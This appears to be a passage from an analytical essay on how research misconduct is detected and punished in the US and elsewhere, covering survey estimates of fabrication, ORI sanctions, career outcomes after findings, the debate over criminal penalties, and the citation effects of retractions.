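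Around 1990, US senators already doubted that universities and other grant holders should be left to handle most fraud themselves, and they asked NSF to consider creating its own integrity office, according to The Scientist's *Government Briefs*. NSF's director, Erich Bloch, told his advisory board that he saw no need for one. NSF gave the job to its inspector general soon afterwards.

Defenders of the arrangement argue that a university can seize notebooks and computers on the day of a complaint, order its employees to cooperate, and consult people who understand the experiment. It can also dismiss someone, which ORI cannot. In 2025 ORI reviewed the records of more than 6,000 institutions to check that they had proper misconduct policies, and its staff of two dozen could not investigate complaints at all of them. In this view, the university gathers the facts and ORI checks the file to guard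 against a whitewash.

The ORI figures support part of this defence, since universities often find misconduct by their own people once a formal investigation is under way. They found it in 66% of the investigated cases that ORI closed in 2025 and 61% of those it closed in 2024. In the United Kingdom, where employers also investigate their own staff, 61% of the investigations reported for 2023/24 upheld an allegation at least in part.

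A biased university would have better opportunities earlier in the process. It can decide that a complaint is too vague to pursue, or that a preliminary inquiry has found too little to justify an investigation. ORI closed 50 such matters in 2025, generally because it agreed with the university that the evidence was insufficient. But ORI was judging a file the university had assembled, and a reviewer can't easily tell which notebooks the university never examined. The high rate of findings may even result from this bias, if universities investigate only when the evidence is too strong to ignore. An outside panel could test this by re-examining a random sample of the complaints that universities dismissed early. Sweden goes further by having a national board make the judgment instead of the employer.

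### Fear of detection in the Dutch survey

The best evidence on how scientists perceive the risk of detection comes from the Netherlands. Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues (2022), in *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors*, invited researchers at 15 universities and 7 university medical centres to answer an anonymous questionnaire about the previous three years. A market research company sent 63,778 emails, and 6,813 people finished the survey. The response rate was 21.2% at the eight institutions that supplied staff addresses, the only ones for which the team could calculate it reliably.

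For the two most sensitive questions, on fabrication and falsification, the team used a randomised-response method, which uses chance to hide each person's true answer. In a simple version, each respondent rolls a die in private, answers "yes" on a one and "no" on a six, and otherwise tells the truth. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is a confession, but the researchers can work out the overall rate. If nobody had fabricated data, one person in six, or 16.7%, would say yes. If 4.3% had, 16.7% plus two-thirds of 4.3%, or about 19.5%, would say yes, so the researchers can work back from 19.5% to 4.3%.

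By this kind of calculation, 4.3% of Dutch researchers had fabricated data in the past three years (95% confidence interval 2.9% to 5.7%), 4.2% had falsified it (2.8% to 5.6%), and 8.3% had done at least one. In the surveys Fanelli pooled, most of which asked directly, only about 2% admitted ever fabricating or falsifying data. The Dutch survey's method may well have drawn out more honest answers.

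It may also have added error. With the die version above, if 5% of respondents misread the instructions and answered at random, they would produce an apparent fabrication rate of about 2.5% even if every scientist were honest. The separate rates for fabrication and falsification add up to 8.5% and the combined rate is 8.3%, so almost nobody seems to have done both. That is odd, because one would expect people who invent data to be unusually willing to alter it. The confidence intervals are wide enough to allow for a larger overlap, but 8.3% is still better treated as a high estimate.

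The survey also asked how likely reviewers were to detect bad practice. Respondents who rated detection one standard deviation more likely (about 1.2 points on a seven-point scale) had 38% lower odds of having fabricated or falsified (odds ratio 0.62, confidence interval 0.44 to 0.88). Starting from the average risk of 8.3%, that means a risk of about 5.3%. The analysis adjusted for field, rank, gender, publication pressure and other factors. Publication pressure, which many people blame for fraud, had no clear link with it (odds ratio 1.09, interval 0.75 to 1.59), although it was associated with more questionable practices.

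Deterrence theory predicts this result, but the result doesn't prove deterrence. As with the Chinese trainee doctors, the causation may run the other way, since anyone who has gotten faked work past two reviewers has learned that reviewers miss things. A third trait, such as conscientiousness, may also lead people both to trust peer review more and to cheat less, and the survey had no question that could distinguish this explanation from deterrence.

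Other results in the survey make a simple deterrence explanation less plausible. The survey asked about detection of questionable practices, such as leaving out a study's flaws, and not about detection of fraud. Respondents who thought reviewers would catch questionable practices were no less likely to engage in them (odds ratio 0.99). Expecting collaborators to catch them had no clear link with fraud either (0.96, interval 0.63 to 1.48), although collaborators are the ones who can see the raw data. Chance could also have played a part. The team tested eleven such factors, and if none had a real effect, a result as strong as the one for reviewers would still appear for at least one of them in roughly 7% of surveys.

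Even if the link is causal, it has little to do with sanctions. A reviewer who suspects a fake usually recommends rejection, so the respondents may have been thinking of a lost publication rather than an investigation. That would fit the criminological evidence that visible guardians prevent more offences than later punishment does.

### A rough estimate of the yearly risk

No official body publishes the chance that a fabricator will be formally punished. Dividing the number of people punished each year by the number who are guilty gives an estimate, but both numbers require assumptions.

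NSF supports about 350,000 scientists, engineers, educators and students a year. It issued one misconduct finding in the six months to March 2026, which suggests about two a year. If 2% of the people it supports have fabricated or falsified data recently enough to face a case, 7,000 are guilty. If the Dutch figure of 8.3% is right, the number is about 29,000.

ORI publishes no count of the researchers it covers, so this estimate assumes that the Public Health Service supports about as many people as NSF does and that both groups cheat at the same rates. It also assumes that each of the 84 university findings in the cases ORI closed in 2025 concerned a different person and led to some penalty. ORI's own two findings happen to match the yearly figure for NSF, so one column covers both agencies.

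| Share of researchers who are guilty | Guilty people among 350,000 | Yearly chance of a federal finding (2 a year) | Yearly chance of a university finding (84 a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7,000 | 0.03% | 1.2% |
| 8.3% | 29,000 | 0.007% | 0.3% |

The yearly chance of a university finding is between 1 in 80 and 1 in 350, and the chance of a federal one is between 1 in 3,500 and 1 in 14,500. Different assumptions could change these numbers a good deal. Many of the 350,000 are students or teachers who never produce data. If only a third do research that could be faked, every chance in the table triples, and the highest becomes 3.6%. But 2025 was a busy year for closures, and using the 49 university findings from 2024 instead cuts the last column by about 40%. Some of the findings concern plagiarism, which the surveys behind the two guilt rates did not count. The 84 findings leave out cases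 that never reach ORI, including privately funded ones, and people who resign before a verdict.

The risk of being caught also varies widely between offenders, which the averages don't show. Someone who altered one data point three years ago faces almost no risk, while critics have twenty chances to notice someone who has faked figures in twenty papers. The repeat offender matters more to the scientific record and is more likely to be caught than the table suggests.

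Federal rules normally allow an allegation for six years. Over that period, a yearly risk of being caught of 0.3% adds up to about 2%, and 1.2% adds up to about 7%. In the earlier example of a researcher who weighed a gain of two years' salary against a penalty of ten, cheating stopped paying when the risk reached 20%. Only the most generous version of the estimate, 3.6% a year, adds up to about that much.

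## Debarment, dismissal and prosecution

When the odds of punishment are this low, a penalty would have to be very severe to make cheating not worth the risk. The usual federal penalty lasts three years, and many of the scientists who receive it are allowed to keep doing publicly funded research as long as colleagues check their data.

### What the orders forbid and how they end

Debarment cuts a scientist off from federal grants and contracts, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *OMB Guidelines to Agencies on Government-wide Debarment and Suspension (Nonprocurement)* (2024) also bar the scientist from taking a leading part in anyone else's. Parrish Law Offices, writing in Science Editor, adds that the ban covers student loans, federally backed mortgages and payment for treating patients on government health insurance. For a physician who does research, losing patient income could hurt more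 than losing grants. Parrish gives the example of Evan Dreyer, who first contested ORI's findings and then agreed to stay away from federal research money for ten years, presumably to keep being paid for treating patients.

A university may let a debarred scientist finish a grant that was already running, but may not renew it. The head of an agency can make a written exception to the ban, and the rules do not cover federal employment.

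The guidelines also forbid agencies to exclude anyone "for the purposes of punishment". Agencies may debar people only to protect the public interest, so debarment is legally a means of incapacitation, and an official would have trouble defending a ban lengthened to frighten other scientists. Officials may consider whether the person has accepted responsibility, which counted against Ariel Fernandez, a former Rice professor. His ban is for 15 years, though the guidelines say bans should generally not exceed three. The judge who recommended the term inferred from his continued denials that he could not be trusted.

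Retraction Watch (2026) traces that case to May 2009, when a graduate student moved an image in a draft figure and found a different one underneath. Rice sent its report to ORI in June 2010 and agreed that year to pay Fernandez $240,000, issue no findings of its own and let him leave in 2011. ORI sent its charge letter in November 2022, and the debarment began in March 2026, almost 17 years after the complaint. Fernandez denies misconduct and says that ORI revived the case because he had argued in 2021 that the COVID virus came from a laboratory. ORI did not comment. At the 10% discount rate used earlier, a penalty 17 years away has about a fifth of the weight of an immediate one.

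A supervision order works differently. Daniel Andrade, a former Oklahoma researcher who falsified data in two grant applications, may join research funded by the Public Health Service only under a plan approved by the Office of Research Integrity (ORI). At least two senior researchers who are not his supervisor or collaborators must inspect his primary data every quarter, check each manuscript and grant application against those data before submission, and report to ORI every six months. His employer must certify that the data are real. This three-year monitoring of one person comes close to the visible police patrols that criminologists credit with preventing crime.

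But the supervision applies to Andrade only if he does federally funded health research. Retraction Watch found him working at a biotechnology company. If he does no Public Health Service research before January 2029, he only has to sign a statement saying so, and the committee will never meet.

Funding bans and supervision orders expire on a set date unless they are for life. McCook reports in *Life After Fraud* that the person's name then comes off the public list kept by the Office of Research Integrity (ORI), but the finding stays online, where a future employer can search for it. On 8 February 2026, ORI's *PHS Administrative Action Report* (2026) listed 31 people. Nineteen were barred from federal funding, four of them for life, and the other 12 were under supervision. The list makes the system look harsher than it is because it overrepresents long sanctions. Someone with a 15-year ban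 stays on it five times as long as someone with a three-year order.

### Who gets the harsher terms

David Resnik, Ferric Fang and colleagues coded ORI's summaries of 343 cases from May 1993 to July 2023 to find what predicted severe penalties. According to Retraction Watch's *What analyzing 30 years of US federal research misconduct sanctions revealed*, 65% of the cases ended in three years of supervision or exclusion from funding. ORI was more likely to bar people from funding, and to impose terms over three years, if it had also told them to retract or correct papers or if they had aggravated the case, for example by interfering with the investigation. People who admitted guilt or had only plagiarised were less likely to be barred from funding, but no more or less likely to get a term over three years. Race, gender, academic rank and the wealth of the institution made no detectable difference.

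Resnik and Fang take this as evidence of fairness, and it does suggest that ORI follows its own criteria. But it also makes deterrence hard to study. Two-thirds of offenders get the same term, and the rest get longer ones because they did something worse, so nobody can compare similar offenders who received different penalties. Reducing penalties for those who confess saves investigators a great deal of work, but a scientist considering misconduct can count on that reduction in advance.

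Even these sanctions were not fully carried out. Thirty-two of the papers that ORI wanted retracted were still standing when the study appeared.

### What becomes of sanctioned scientists

*Science* published the first of three main studies of later careers, by Barbara Redman and Jon Merz, in 2008. ORI had found 106 people guilty between 1994 and 2001, and Redman and Merz studied the 43 who were established scientists rather than students or research fellows. Wayne State University's *Scientific Misconduct* (2008) reports that all 43 had been barred from Public Health Service advisory boards and two-thirds from grants and contracts. Of the 28 whom Redman and Merz could trace, 23 had worked at universities at the time of the offence. Ten of those 23 were still in academia and eight had moved to industry.

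*Does fraud mean career death?* (Katsnelson) reports on 37 researchers sanctioned for misconduct whose publication records could be found. Of these, 19 still published at least one paper a year and 12 had stopped completely. The group's average had fallen from 2.1 papers a year to 1.0. Seven researchers agreed to an interview. They described financial and personal hardship, and several said they had wanted to appeal but could not afford to. Redman thought these seven were "probably survivors", so the people who fared worst are likely missing from the interviews.

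Galbraith's *Life After Research Misconduct* used a larger sample and a less demanding test. He looked for any sign of research activity by 284 people whom ORI had sanctioned between 1992 and 2016, and found it for 134 of them (47.2%). He counted research jobs and federal funding as well as publications, though some news reports said that nearly half had gone on publishing. Medical Brief's *Many discredited US scientists get a second chance* adds that 23 of the 284 had NIH funding after their sanction. Of those, 17 (6% of the sample) won $101 million for 61 new projects, an average of about $6 million each. Faculty members were the most likely to continue in research, and students and technicians were less likely to.

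The $101 million caused some outrage. A reader's comment under Retraction Watch's (2017) news digest rightly notes that ORI had debarred 152 of the 284, but Galbraith does not report whether any of the 17 were among them. If they were only under supervision, they had been free to apply for funding all along.

Stern, Casadevall and colleagues (2014), in *Financial costs and personal consequences of research misconduct resulting in retracted publications*, found much worse outcomes. Of 44 faculty members who had published in the three years before ORI named them, 24 (55%) had no papers in PubMed in the three years after. A separate search covering the whole careers of 35 scientists found that their median output fell from 2.9 papers a year to 0.25. NIH funding to sanctioned investigators fell about 70%, from $23.2 million in the five years before the ORI report to $6.8 million in the five years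 after.

These results conflict less than the headlines did. If a professor published three papers a year before a misconduct finding and one paper in the four years after it, Stern and colleagues would record a 92% fall in output, while Galbraith would record a career that continued. The studies are fairly close on the share of people who disappear from research, at 32% for Redman and Merz, 53% for Galbraith and 55% for Stern and colleagues. Redman and Merz left out junior people, who are the most likely to disappear. Stern and colleagues searched under the scientist's old institution, which misses anyone who moved and kept publishing.

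The funding figures differ mainly because the studies cover different lengths of time. A three-year ban takes up most of the five-year window that Stern and colleagues used, so they would miss many people who came back later. Galbraith could follow some scientists for more than 20 years. Most likely, over half of sanctioned scientists leave research, most of the others do much less of it, and a small group, largely professors, recovers completely.

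### Deterred, shut out or filtered

None of this shows that sanctioned scientists became more honest. The drop in their output has several possible causes, each with different implications for fraud.

Incapacitation is the simplest way a sanction can reduce misconduct, because people without grants or laboratories produce fewer papers, and so fewer fake ones. Stern and colleagues found that total publications fell by 70% over three years and 75% over six. If the federal ban were the main cause, output should have recovered after the usual three years. Funding had also begun to drop before ORI published its report. Stern and colleagues suggest that either the university's investigation had already damaged the scientist's productivity or money trouble had helped to cause the misconduct. So employers, and colleagues who stop collaborating, probably do more to remove offenders than the federal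 ban does.

Specific deterrence concerns the people who stay in research. They might fabricate less because the experience frightened them, but testing that would require checking their later papers, and these studies only counted papers and grants. Redman herself asked in 2008 whether the scientists who went on publishing had learned their lesson or whether their later work was suspect.

Selection would complicate any answer. In the career-long search by Stern and colleagues, five of the 35 scientists published more after the misconduct finding than before. Four of those five had plagiarised or falsified letters of collaboration, and only one had faked data. Redman also noted that plagiarists received lighter penalties and were more likely to keep publishing. If the scientists who kept publishing had clean records afterwards, the reason might be that few of them had invented results in the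 first place.

A workable test would be to screen images in papers that sanctioned scientists published after their return and in papers by similar scientists with no finding against them. The screeners would not know which papers came from which group.

### Repeat offenders

There is no published rate of reoffending. There are cases, and Undark's *Repeat Offenders* (2018) collects several.

Ricky Malhotra confessed to the University of Michigan in November 2007 that he had done only 50% to 60% of the experiments expected of him. By then he had a post at the University of Chicago, where he continued to manipulate data. Michigan did not pursue the case for nearly three years after the confession. His former supervisor, Richard Miller, noticed him publishing from Chicago but said nothing, because Michigan had told Miller to give any prospective employer the dates of Malhotra's employment and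 "nothing else". ORI announced its finding in 2016. Malhotra had made up more than 70 experiments across the two universities.

Malhotra had not yet received any federal penalty when he reoffended, so his case is not evidence that debarment fails to deter. The employer's part of the process failed. After he lost his place in one laboratory, another hired him, apparently without calling Miller.

Mahandranauth Chetram is a better example of failed specific deterrence. According to ORI, he committed misconduct at Emory University after learning that Georgetown had found him guilty of it. In another case, University of Illinois officials and a departing professor's lawyer negotiated a statement that disclosed substantiated allegations and offered the full report if the professor signed a release. Two universities asked about the professor, and one hired him with tenure without requesting the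 report. It later dismissed him for what C.K. Gunsalus, then an Illinois administrator, called "the same exact behavior".

Universities are discreet because an investigation may clear the accused, federal rules limit disclosure to people who need to know, and administrators fear defamation suits. Baylor College of Medicine fired the neuroscientist Kimon Angelides, who then sued the college, its investigating committee and some of the witnesses. He dropped the suit after ORI upheld the misconduct finding.

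The number of people caught twice doesn't show how common reoffending is. Resnik's group counted breaking an earlier agreement with ORI as an aggravating factor, so at least some sanctioned scientists broke their terms. A raw rate would mislead because more than half of sanctioned scientists leave research and can't reoffend there, while critics watch the rest unusually closely. Offenders tend to have committed misconduct more than once by the time of their first finding. Only 17 of Redman and Merz's 43 scientists had a single infraction, according to Knowledgespeak's *Experts examine consequences of scientific misconduct*.

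### The argument over prison

Dong-Pyou Han, a biomedical scientist at Iowa State University, added human blood containing HIV antibodies to rabbit samples so that an experimental vaccine would seem to work. He admitted it and resigned in 2013, and ORI settled for a three-year exclusion from federal research money, according to POZ's *Iowa Professor Resigns After Falsifying HIV Vaccine Research* (2013). Prosecutors then charged Han, who pleaded guilty to two counts of making false statements to NIH. In July 2015 a judge sentenced him to 57 months in prison and ordered him to repay more than $7.2 million, as Chemistry World reported. An appeals court upheld the sentence the following January. The judge said he did not fear that Han would commit more crimes if he got probation, so prison was not needed for specific deterrence or incapacitation.

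Very few scientists receive criminal penalties, as Han did. Oransky and Marcus (2017), in *Chinese courts call for death penalty for researchers who commit fraud*, counted 39 worldwide who were penalized between 1975 and 2015 for conduct connected with their work. Some had misused funds or taken part in bribery, and one case involved murder with cyanide from the workplace. In that period, about five, or under 2%, of the more than 250 ORI cases led to criminal sanctions.

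Redman and the bioethicist Arthur Caplan made the most interesting case for changing this in 2005. As Bülow and Helgesson (2018) summarise it in *Criminalization of scientific misconduct*, a junior researcher who fails to publish in good journals will lose the chance of funding and a career anyway. The worst penalty for fraud is then no worse than the usual result of honest failure, so a postdoc who is close to failing has almost nothing to lose by cheating. Prison would be a penalty that honest failure doesn't carry. Benjamin Sovacool also argued in 2005 that criminal law would deter deliberate fraud, give the accused proper due process and relieve universities of investigations they handle badly.

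In *The case for criminalizing scientific misconduct*, Said (2024) argues for a federal statute specific to scientific misconduct. Prosecutors now have to rely on laws against mail fraud, wire fraud and false statements to the government, and typically use them only in cases involving grant applications. The new statute would also cover faked papers, and would stop researchers from escaping liability by claiming they kept no records. Said estimates that if one suspect Alzheimer's paper delayed a treatment by a year, 36 million years of healthy life were lost. Whether it caused any delay is uncertain, because the paper was one of many behind the theory it supported and nobody knows whether there was a treatment to delay.

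Said answers the objection that prison would not deter scientists by asking why they should differ from other fraudsters. Perhaps they don't, but then the criminology described earlier applies to them too, and it suggests that an imminent threat deters better than a longer sentence. Redman and Caplan's postdoc faces no such threat. If there are 7,000 guilty researchers, the lower estimate in the previous section, and ORI makes its usual ten findings a year, a fabricator's chance of a finding over six years is about 0.9%. If 2% of findings lead to a conviction, the chance of conviction is about one in 6,000. Even if prison is as bad as losing 20 years' salary, the expected loss is about a day's pay. The chance of prison would have to be 10% to offset a gain of two years' salary. Advocates do want more prosecutions, but most of the extra deterrence would then come from prosecutors and investigators,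 and a statute does not fund them.

Bülow and Helgesson accept that serious fraud may be wrong and harmful enough to justify criminal law, but they object to where its advocates draw the line. Sovacool would criminalise fabrication, falsification and plagiarism but not selective reporting. The law would then cover someone who copies two stock sentences into a methods section but not someone who withholds results showing that a new drug can kill. Bülow and Helgesson also worry that researchers would conclude that anything still legal "does not count". Most cases would fall below the criminal threshold and stay with the universities, so the relief Sovacool promises might be small.

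Bülow and Helgesson also worry that the threat of prison would silence witnesses. Oransky and Marcus, who favour jail for major offenders, concede this and add that the accused might fight harder through lawyers. They reply that investigators now catch so few people that there is little to lose. That reply seems weak, because if few cases come to light and colleagues report many of them, losing even some of those colleagues would be a serious loss.

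### What nobody has tested

Severe sanctions push many offenders out of research and reduce the output and funding of most who stay. Nobody has measured whether these sanctions reduce fraud by anyone else. Merz told Ball (2008), in *Crime and punishment in the lab*, that his own results could undermine the deterrent effect of the belief that punishment means banishment. It is also unknown whether scientists hold that belief or whether the studies changed it.

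ORI's move to lighter penalties around 2010 could be used to study deterrence. By Parrish's count, certification and supervision made up 18 of ORI's 58 sanctions in 2005–2009 and 41 of 62 in 2010–2015. Over roughly the same years, debarments fell from 16 to eight and voluntary exclusions from 24 to 13. If losing access to grants deters fraud better than supervision does, image manipulation should have grown faster after 2010 in research under ORI's authority than in similar American work without Public Health Service money. Screening both sets of papers would give a rough answer. A finding of no difference would be hard to interpret, though, because few scientists are likely to have noticed that the penalties had become lighter.

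## Retraction and the loss of reputation

Most scientists who have a paper retracted never hear from ORI or a debarment official. Their reputations can still suffer badly, because other scientists read the retraction notice and decide how much to trust the rest of their work. This penalty involves no hearing and has no fixed term.

In 1987 NIH censured Charles Glueck, a leading cholesterol researcher with some 200 publications, for serious misconduct in a paper in *Pediatrics*. He had to resign from the University of Cincinnati and never received NIH money again, but he found a post at a local hospital and was still doing research in 2014. In *The Career Effects of Scandal* (2015), Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger start from this case and study what happens to a scientist's earlier, unretracted papers.

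### How readers revise their opinion

Their theory treats a reader as someone updating a belief. Suppose readers put the chance that a scientist's results are reliable at R. Reliable scientists sometimes have a paper retracted too, but unreliable ones have it happen k times as often. After a retraction, a reader who follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief on new evidence, lowers the estimate to

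R / (R + (1 − R) × k)

The table works this out for a weak signal, such as an honest mistake might be, and for a strong one, such as fraud.

| Belief before the retraction | After a weak signal (k = 2) | After a strong signal (k = 25) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 26% |
| 50% | 33% | 4% |
| 20% | 11% | 1% |

When a retraction is only weak evidence against a scientist, it does the most damage to those readers were undecided about, because readers attribute an eminent scientist's retraction to bad luck. When the evidence is strong, eminent scientists lose the most reputation because they have more to lose.

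To test this, Azoulay and colleagues identified 376 faculty members at US medical schools who had a paper retracted before 2009. They compared them with 759 faculty members who had written the neighbouring articles in the same journal issues. They counted citations only to papers published before the retraction, because the quality of those papers can't change when their author loses a grant or a collaborator. They also dropped earlier papers on the same narrow topic as the retracted one, since scientists may abandon a topic without thinking any worse of the author.

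Citations to the earlier papers fell by 10.7% relative to the controls, and the gap widened over the years. The fall was 17.6% after misconduct and 8.2% after a mistake. Eminent authors, meaning the top quarter by citations or by NIH funding, lost the most, but only in misconduct cases. There is clear statistical evidence that eminent authors lose more after misconduct than after a mistake, but weaker evidence that they lose more than less eminent authors who also committed misconduct.

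The ratio of misconduct to mistakes among retractions was about the same for eminent authors as for others. If eminence were a sign of honesty, the ratio should have been lower for eminent authors. Readers may therefore be overreacting to fraud by famous scientists, or they may hear about it more often. Azoulay and colleagues also suggest that scientists may punish a disgraced star by not citing their work, which could discourage misconduct, but they did not test this.

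Public records clearly blamed only 24 of these 376 authors. Most of the people blamed in notices and investigations were students, research fellows or technicians, whom the study left out. So the 17.6% loss fell largely on laboratory heads and other faculty whose names were on a bad paper, though some of them may have been guilty. If readers do punish supervisors this way, they are punishing people who usually don't meet the federal definition of recklessness.

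### Who stops publishing

Memon, Makovi and AlShebli (2023), in *Characterizing the effect of retractions on publishing careers*, studied whether people stay in science after a retraction. They followed 14,579 authors on 4,578 papers that journals retracted between 1990 and 2015. They excluded mass retractions and authors with more than one retraction, so serial fabricators are mostly missing. Makovi and AlShebli disclose that the retraction of one of their own papers prompted the study.

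Most of the 14,579 authors in the study were still publishing in 2020. Of those who had stopped by then, 45.9% published their last paper in the year of the retraction or the year before. This is the study's best-known number, and it is easy to misread as a share of all authors. It covers about 2,400 people, or one in six of the total.

Those who left were mostly beginners. On average they had been publishing for 2.5 years and had about five papers, compared with 13.4 years and 69 papers for those who stayed longer. Women made up 30% of those who left and about 25% of those who stayed longer.

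Many new researchers would have left publishing even without a retraction. A doctoral student who publishes one paper and then takes a job in industry counts as having left, and if the journal retracts that paper within a year, the departure seems to coincide with the retraction. Memon and colleagues accounted for this by matching 2,743 retracted authors to similar scientists who had no retraction and had published in the same year as the retracted paper. The retracted authors still left earlier. The gap was larger for retractions that drew more attention online, although 64% of the retracted papers drew none.

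A second analysis estimated that the yearly chance of leaving was nearly six times as high after a retraction as before it. That is probably an overestimate, because the analysis included only people who kept publishing at least until the faulty paper came out, so few could have left in the earlier years.

Authors left at fairly similar rates whatever the reason for the retraction. The paper's figures imply that about 19% of those with a misconduct retraction stopped publishing around that time, compared with 21% for plagiarism and 15% for a mistake. These rates exclude people who had stopped publishing well before the retraction. If a retraction pushes beginners out, it seems to push out honest ones almost as readily as dishonest ones, which makes it a poorly targeted penalty.

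Authors who continued to publish after a retraction kept more of their old collaborators over the next five years, and found more new ones, than matched scientists without a retraction, though the old collaborators who stayed were less senior and less productive. An author whom every collaborator dropped would probably have stopped publishing and so been left out of this comparison. Sharma and Mukherjee (2023), in *The Ripple Effect of Retraction on an Author's Collaboration Network*, also found little sign of isolation among 24,209 authors with retracted papers. But they compared authors by calendar year, not before and after each retraction, so their result is weak evidence of what a retraction changes.

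### Co-authors and former collaborators

Reputational punishment for misconduct spreads to co-authors who did nothing wrong. Mongeon and Larivière (2014), in *Costly Collaborations*, used retraction notices and web searches to separate those responsible from their co-authors on biomedical papers retracted between 1996 and 2006. Of 79 people held responsible for fraud, 45 published nothing in the next five years. Among the innocent co-authors, 27.6% published nothing after a retraction for fraud and 20.3% after one for error, compared with 12.1% of a control group. Median output fell by 50% after fraud, 39% after error and 18% among the controls. First authors, often the most junior people on a paper, lost the most.

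The 12.1% is doubtful because the same table lists 358 controls who stopped publishing, which is 19% of the 1,862 in the group. Other counts in the paper fit 12.1% better. If 19% were right, a retraction for error would make almost no difference to whether a co-author kept publishing, and the effect of fraud would be about half as large.

In *Guilt by association*, Hussinger and Pellens started from 36 cases in which ORI had found misconduct and identified 856 scientists who had worked with the offender in the previous five years but had no part in the affected papers. Even excluding papers written with the offender, these scientists' work received 8–9% fewer citations than that of comparable scientists. ORI names the guilty person and describes the offence in detail, so readers could have distinguished the offender from uninvolved colleagues, but apparently many did not.

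The drop began in the year before ORI published its finding. Hussinger and Pellens attribute this to rumours. That is plausible, but the same drop would appear if the two groups had already been diverging for some other reason.

Junior people seem to suffer most within a team. Jin, Jones and colleagues compared co-authors of the same retracted paper, and according to Azoulay and colleagues, the senior authors were mostly unharmed while their junior co-authors were often badly hurt. This need not contradict the finding about eminent scientists, because the comparisons differ. Azoulay and colleagues compared famous professors with less famous ones who had retractions of their own, whereas Jin's team compared professors with their own students. The belief model can accommodate both results. If readers are already almost certain that a professor is reliable, one ambiguous retraction barely changes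 their view. They know very little about the student, so the same retraction can change their view of the student much more.

Mongeon and Larivière think that punishing innocent co-authors for a colleague's fraud should make them more vigilant, since they see the work before any journal does and have their own careers to protect. Hussinger and Pellens draw the opposite conclusion, that scientists who expect to share the disgrace will keep quiet about a colleague's misconduct. Neither pair tested its claim.

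They could both be right, because the incentives change at publication. Before publication, a co-author who spots an invented figure can insist on removing it and lose little. After publication, exposing the figure leads to a retraction. Suppose a retraction would do the co-author 10 units of harm and there is a 5% chance that somebody else will expose the figure. Staying silent then does the co-author 0.5 units of harm on average, and speaking up does 10. A penalty on co-authors therefore encourages checking before publication and concealment after it. The penalty can't encourage checking by former collaborators who never saw the fake data, though it might make people choosier about whom they work with.

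Whistleblowers face other harms too. Hussinger and Pellens cite a 1999 survey by Lubalin and Matheson, who found that whistleblowers fared worse during an investigation than accused scientists who were later cleared. Both groups reported limited long-term effects.

### Honest mistakes

The calculation changes if readers are more lenient with authors who report their own errors. Lu, Jin and colleagues (2013), in *The Retraction Penalty*, found that a single retraction cut citations to an author's earlier papers by an average of 6.9% a year, but that the loss disappeared when the authors had reported the error themselves. Clancy's review of this research, *Does Science Self-Correct?*, puts self-reported cases at about 22% of the retractions. In the rest, the citation loss reached about 10% after a few years.

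A scientist who finds a contaminated sample in an old experiment can apparently report it without readers turning against the rest of their work, but may well lose citations if somebody else finds it first. This pattern is the best evidence against the common argument that the stigma of retraction stops honest scientists from correcting their work.

I wouldn't call the argument refuted, though, and there are three reasons for doubt.

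Authors who report their own errors may already have had readers' trust or made smaller errors. Leniency also encourages self-reporting only among scientists who know about it, and a beginner who has watched a colleague's career stall after a retraction may expect the same. Nobody can count the scientists who found a mistake and said nothing, so the studies can't show how many corrections fear has prevented.

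Honest errors also hurt authors' reputations when the authors don't get credit for reporting them. The 8.2% loss that Azoulay and colleagues found after mistakes covers all mistakes, whoever reported them. It is unknown whether readers are as lenient toward a co-author who reports somebody else's fraud, which is the case that matters most for detection.

Any leniency depends on readers knowing why a journal retracted the paper, and many notices make that hard. Some are only one sentence long. Memon and colleagues had up to five people read each of 1,250 notices, and for 14% of them the readers found no reason or could not agree on one. Azoulay and colleagues argue for more transparent notices. The Retraction Watch database has a separate label for papers that a journal retracts and replaces, which identifies some cases where the work was worth saving. But even ORI's detailed findings did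 not protect the innocent collaborators.

Honest authors may also be getting harder to tell apart from dishonest ones. In *Retractions of publications on central nervous system tumors*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2026) attributed 81% of 582 retractions to misconduct and under 3% to error alone. Their misconduct category is broad, including missing ethics approval, and nearly a third of the papers came from paper mills. Still, a reader who knows that most retractions in a field involve misconduct will reasonably suspect it when a notice gives no reason.

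### Retracted papers that scientists still cite

Readers can punish an author only if they learn about the retraction, and many seem not to. Of the 515 tumour papers in Gao's sample that had been cited, 462 (90%) were cited after retraction, and 182 (35%) were cited more often after it than before. The second figure is less alarming than it looks because journals retracted half of the 582 papers in the sample within about 2.2 years of publication, which left little time for earlier citations.

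Comparisons with similar papers show that retraction strongly reduces citations. According to *Self-correction in science*, it cuts a paper's citations to less than half, leaving about two a year. Some of the remaining citations may be critical, or come from articles already in press when the notice appeared, and a simple count can't separate these from citations by people who still believe the result.

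Continued citation of a retracted paper weakens the penalty in two ways. The author keeps some credit wherever an employer or funder looks only at citation totals. And a scientist who cites the paper in good faith has presumably not heard of the retraction, so is unlikely to think worse of its author. Retraction also does not undo the benefits the author gained while people trusted the paper. Azoulay and colleagues point out that papers later retracted attract unusually many citations beforehand, and that undetected fakes probably also bring their authors better trainees and equipment.

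Retraction was also very unlikely over the period these studies cover. Journals retracted roughly one article in 10,000, while Bik and colleagues found signs of deliberate manipulation in about 2% of the papers they screened. If both rates held across the literature, a manipulated paper had at most a 1 in 200 chance of retraction. If retraction cuts citations to the author's earlier work by 17.6%, the expected loss from publishing a manipulated paper is less than 0.1% of those citations. Retractions have become more common since, but they would have to become many times more common for this loss alone to outweigh the gain from a good publication.

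### What colleagues do afterwards

All these studies measure what a retraction costs people already connected to it, so they say nothing direct about general deterrence.

The nearest evidence concerns whole fields. In *Retractions*, Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2014) used a keyword-matching tool to find some 60,000 papers on topics closely related to those of over 1,100 retracted papers. Citations to the related papers fell by about 6% compared with control articles from the same journals. New publications in the affected fields also declined, and NIH funding declined even more sharply.

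Some of this is sensible caution about results that might be wrong, but reputation seems to matter too. Even among retractions that completely invalidated the original result, neighbouring papers lost more citations after fraud than after an honest mistake. Scientists in industry, who presumably care less about academic standing, reacted much less than academics did. Avoiding a field after a fraud can also delay useful research. After the South Korean scientist Woo-Suk Hwang's claim to have cloned human embryos proved fraudulent, some researchers left the area, and it took several years for others to follow up the useful findings in the retracted work.

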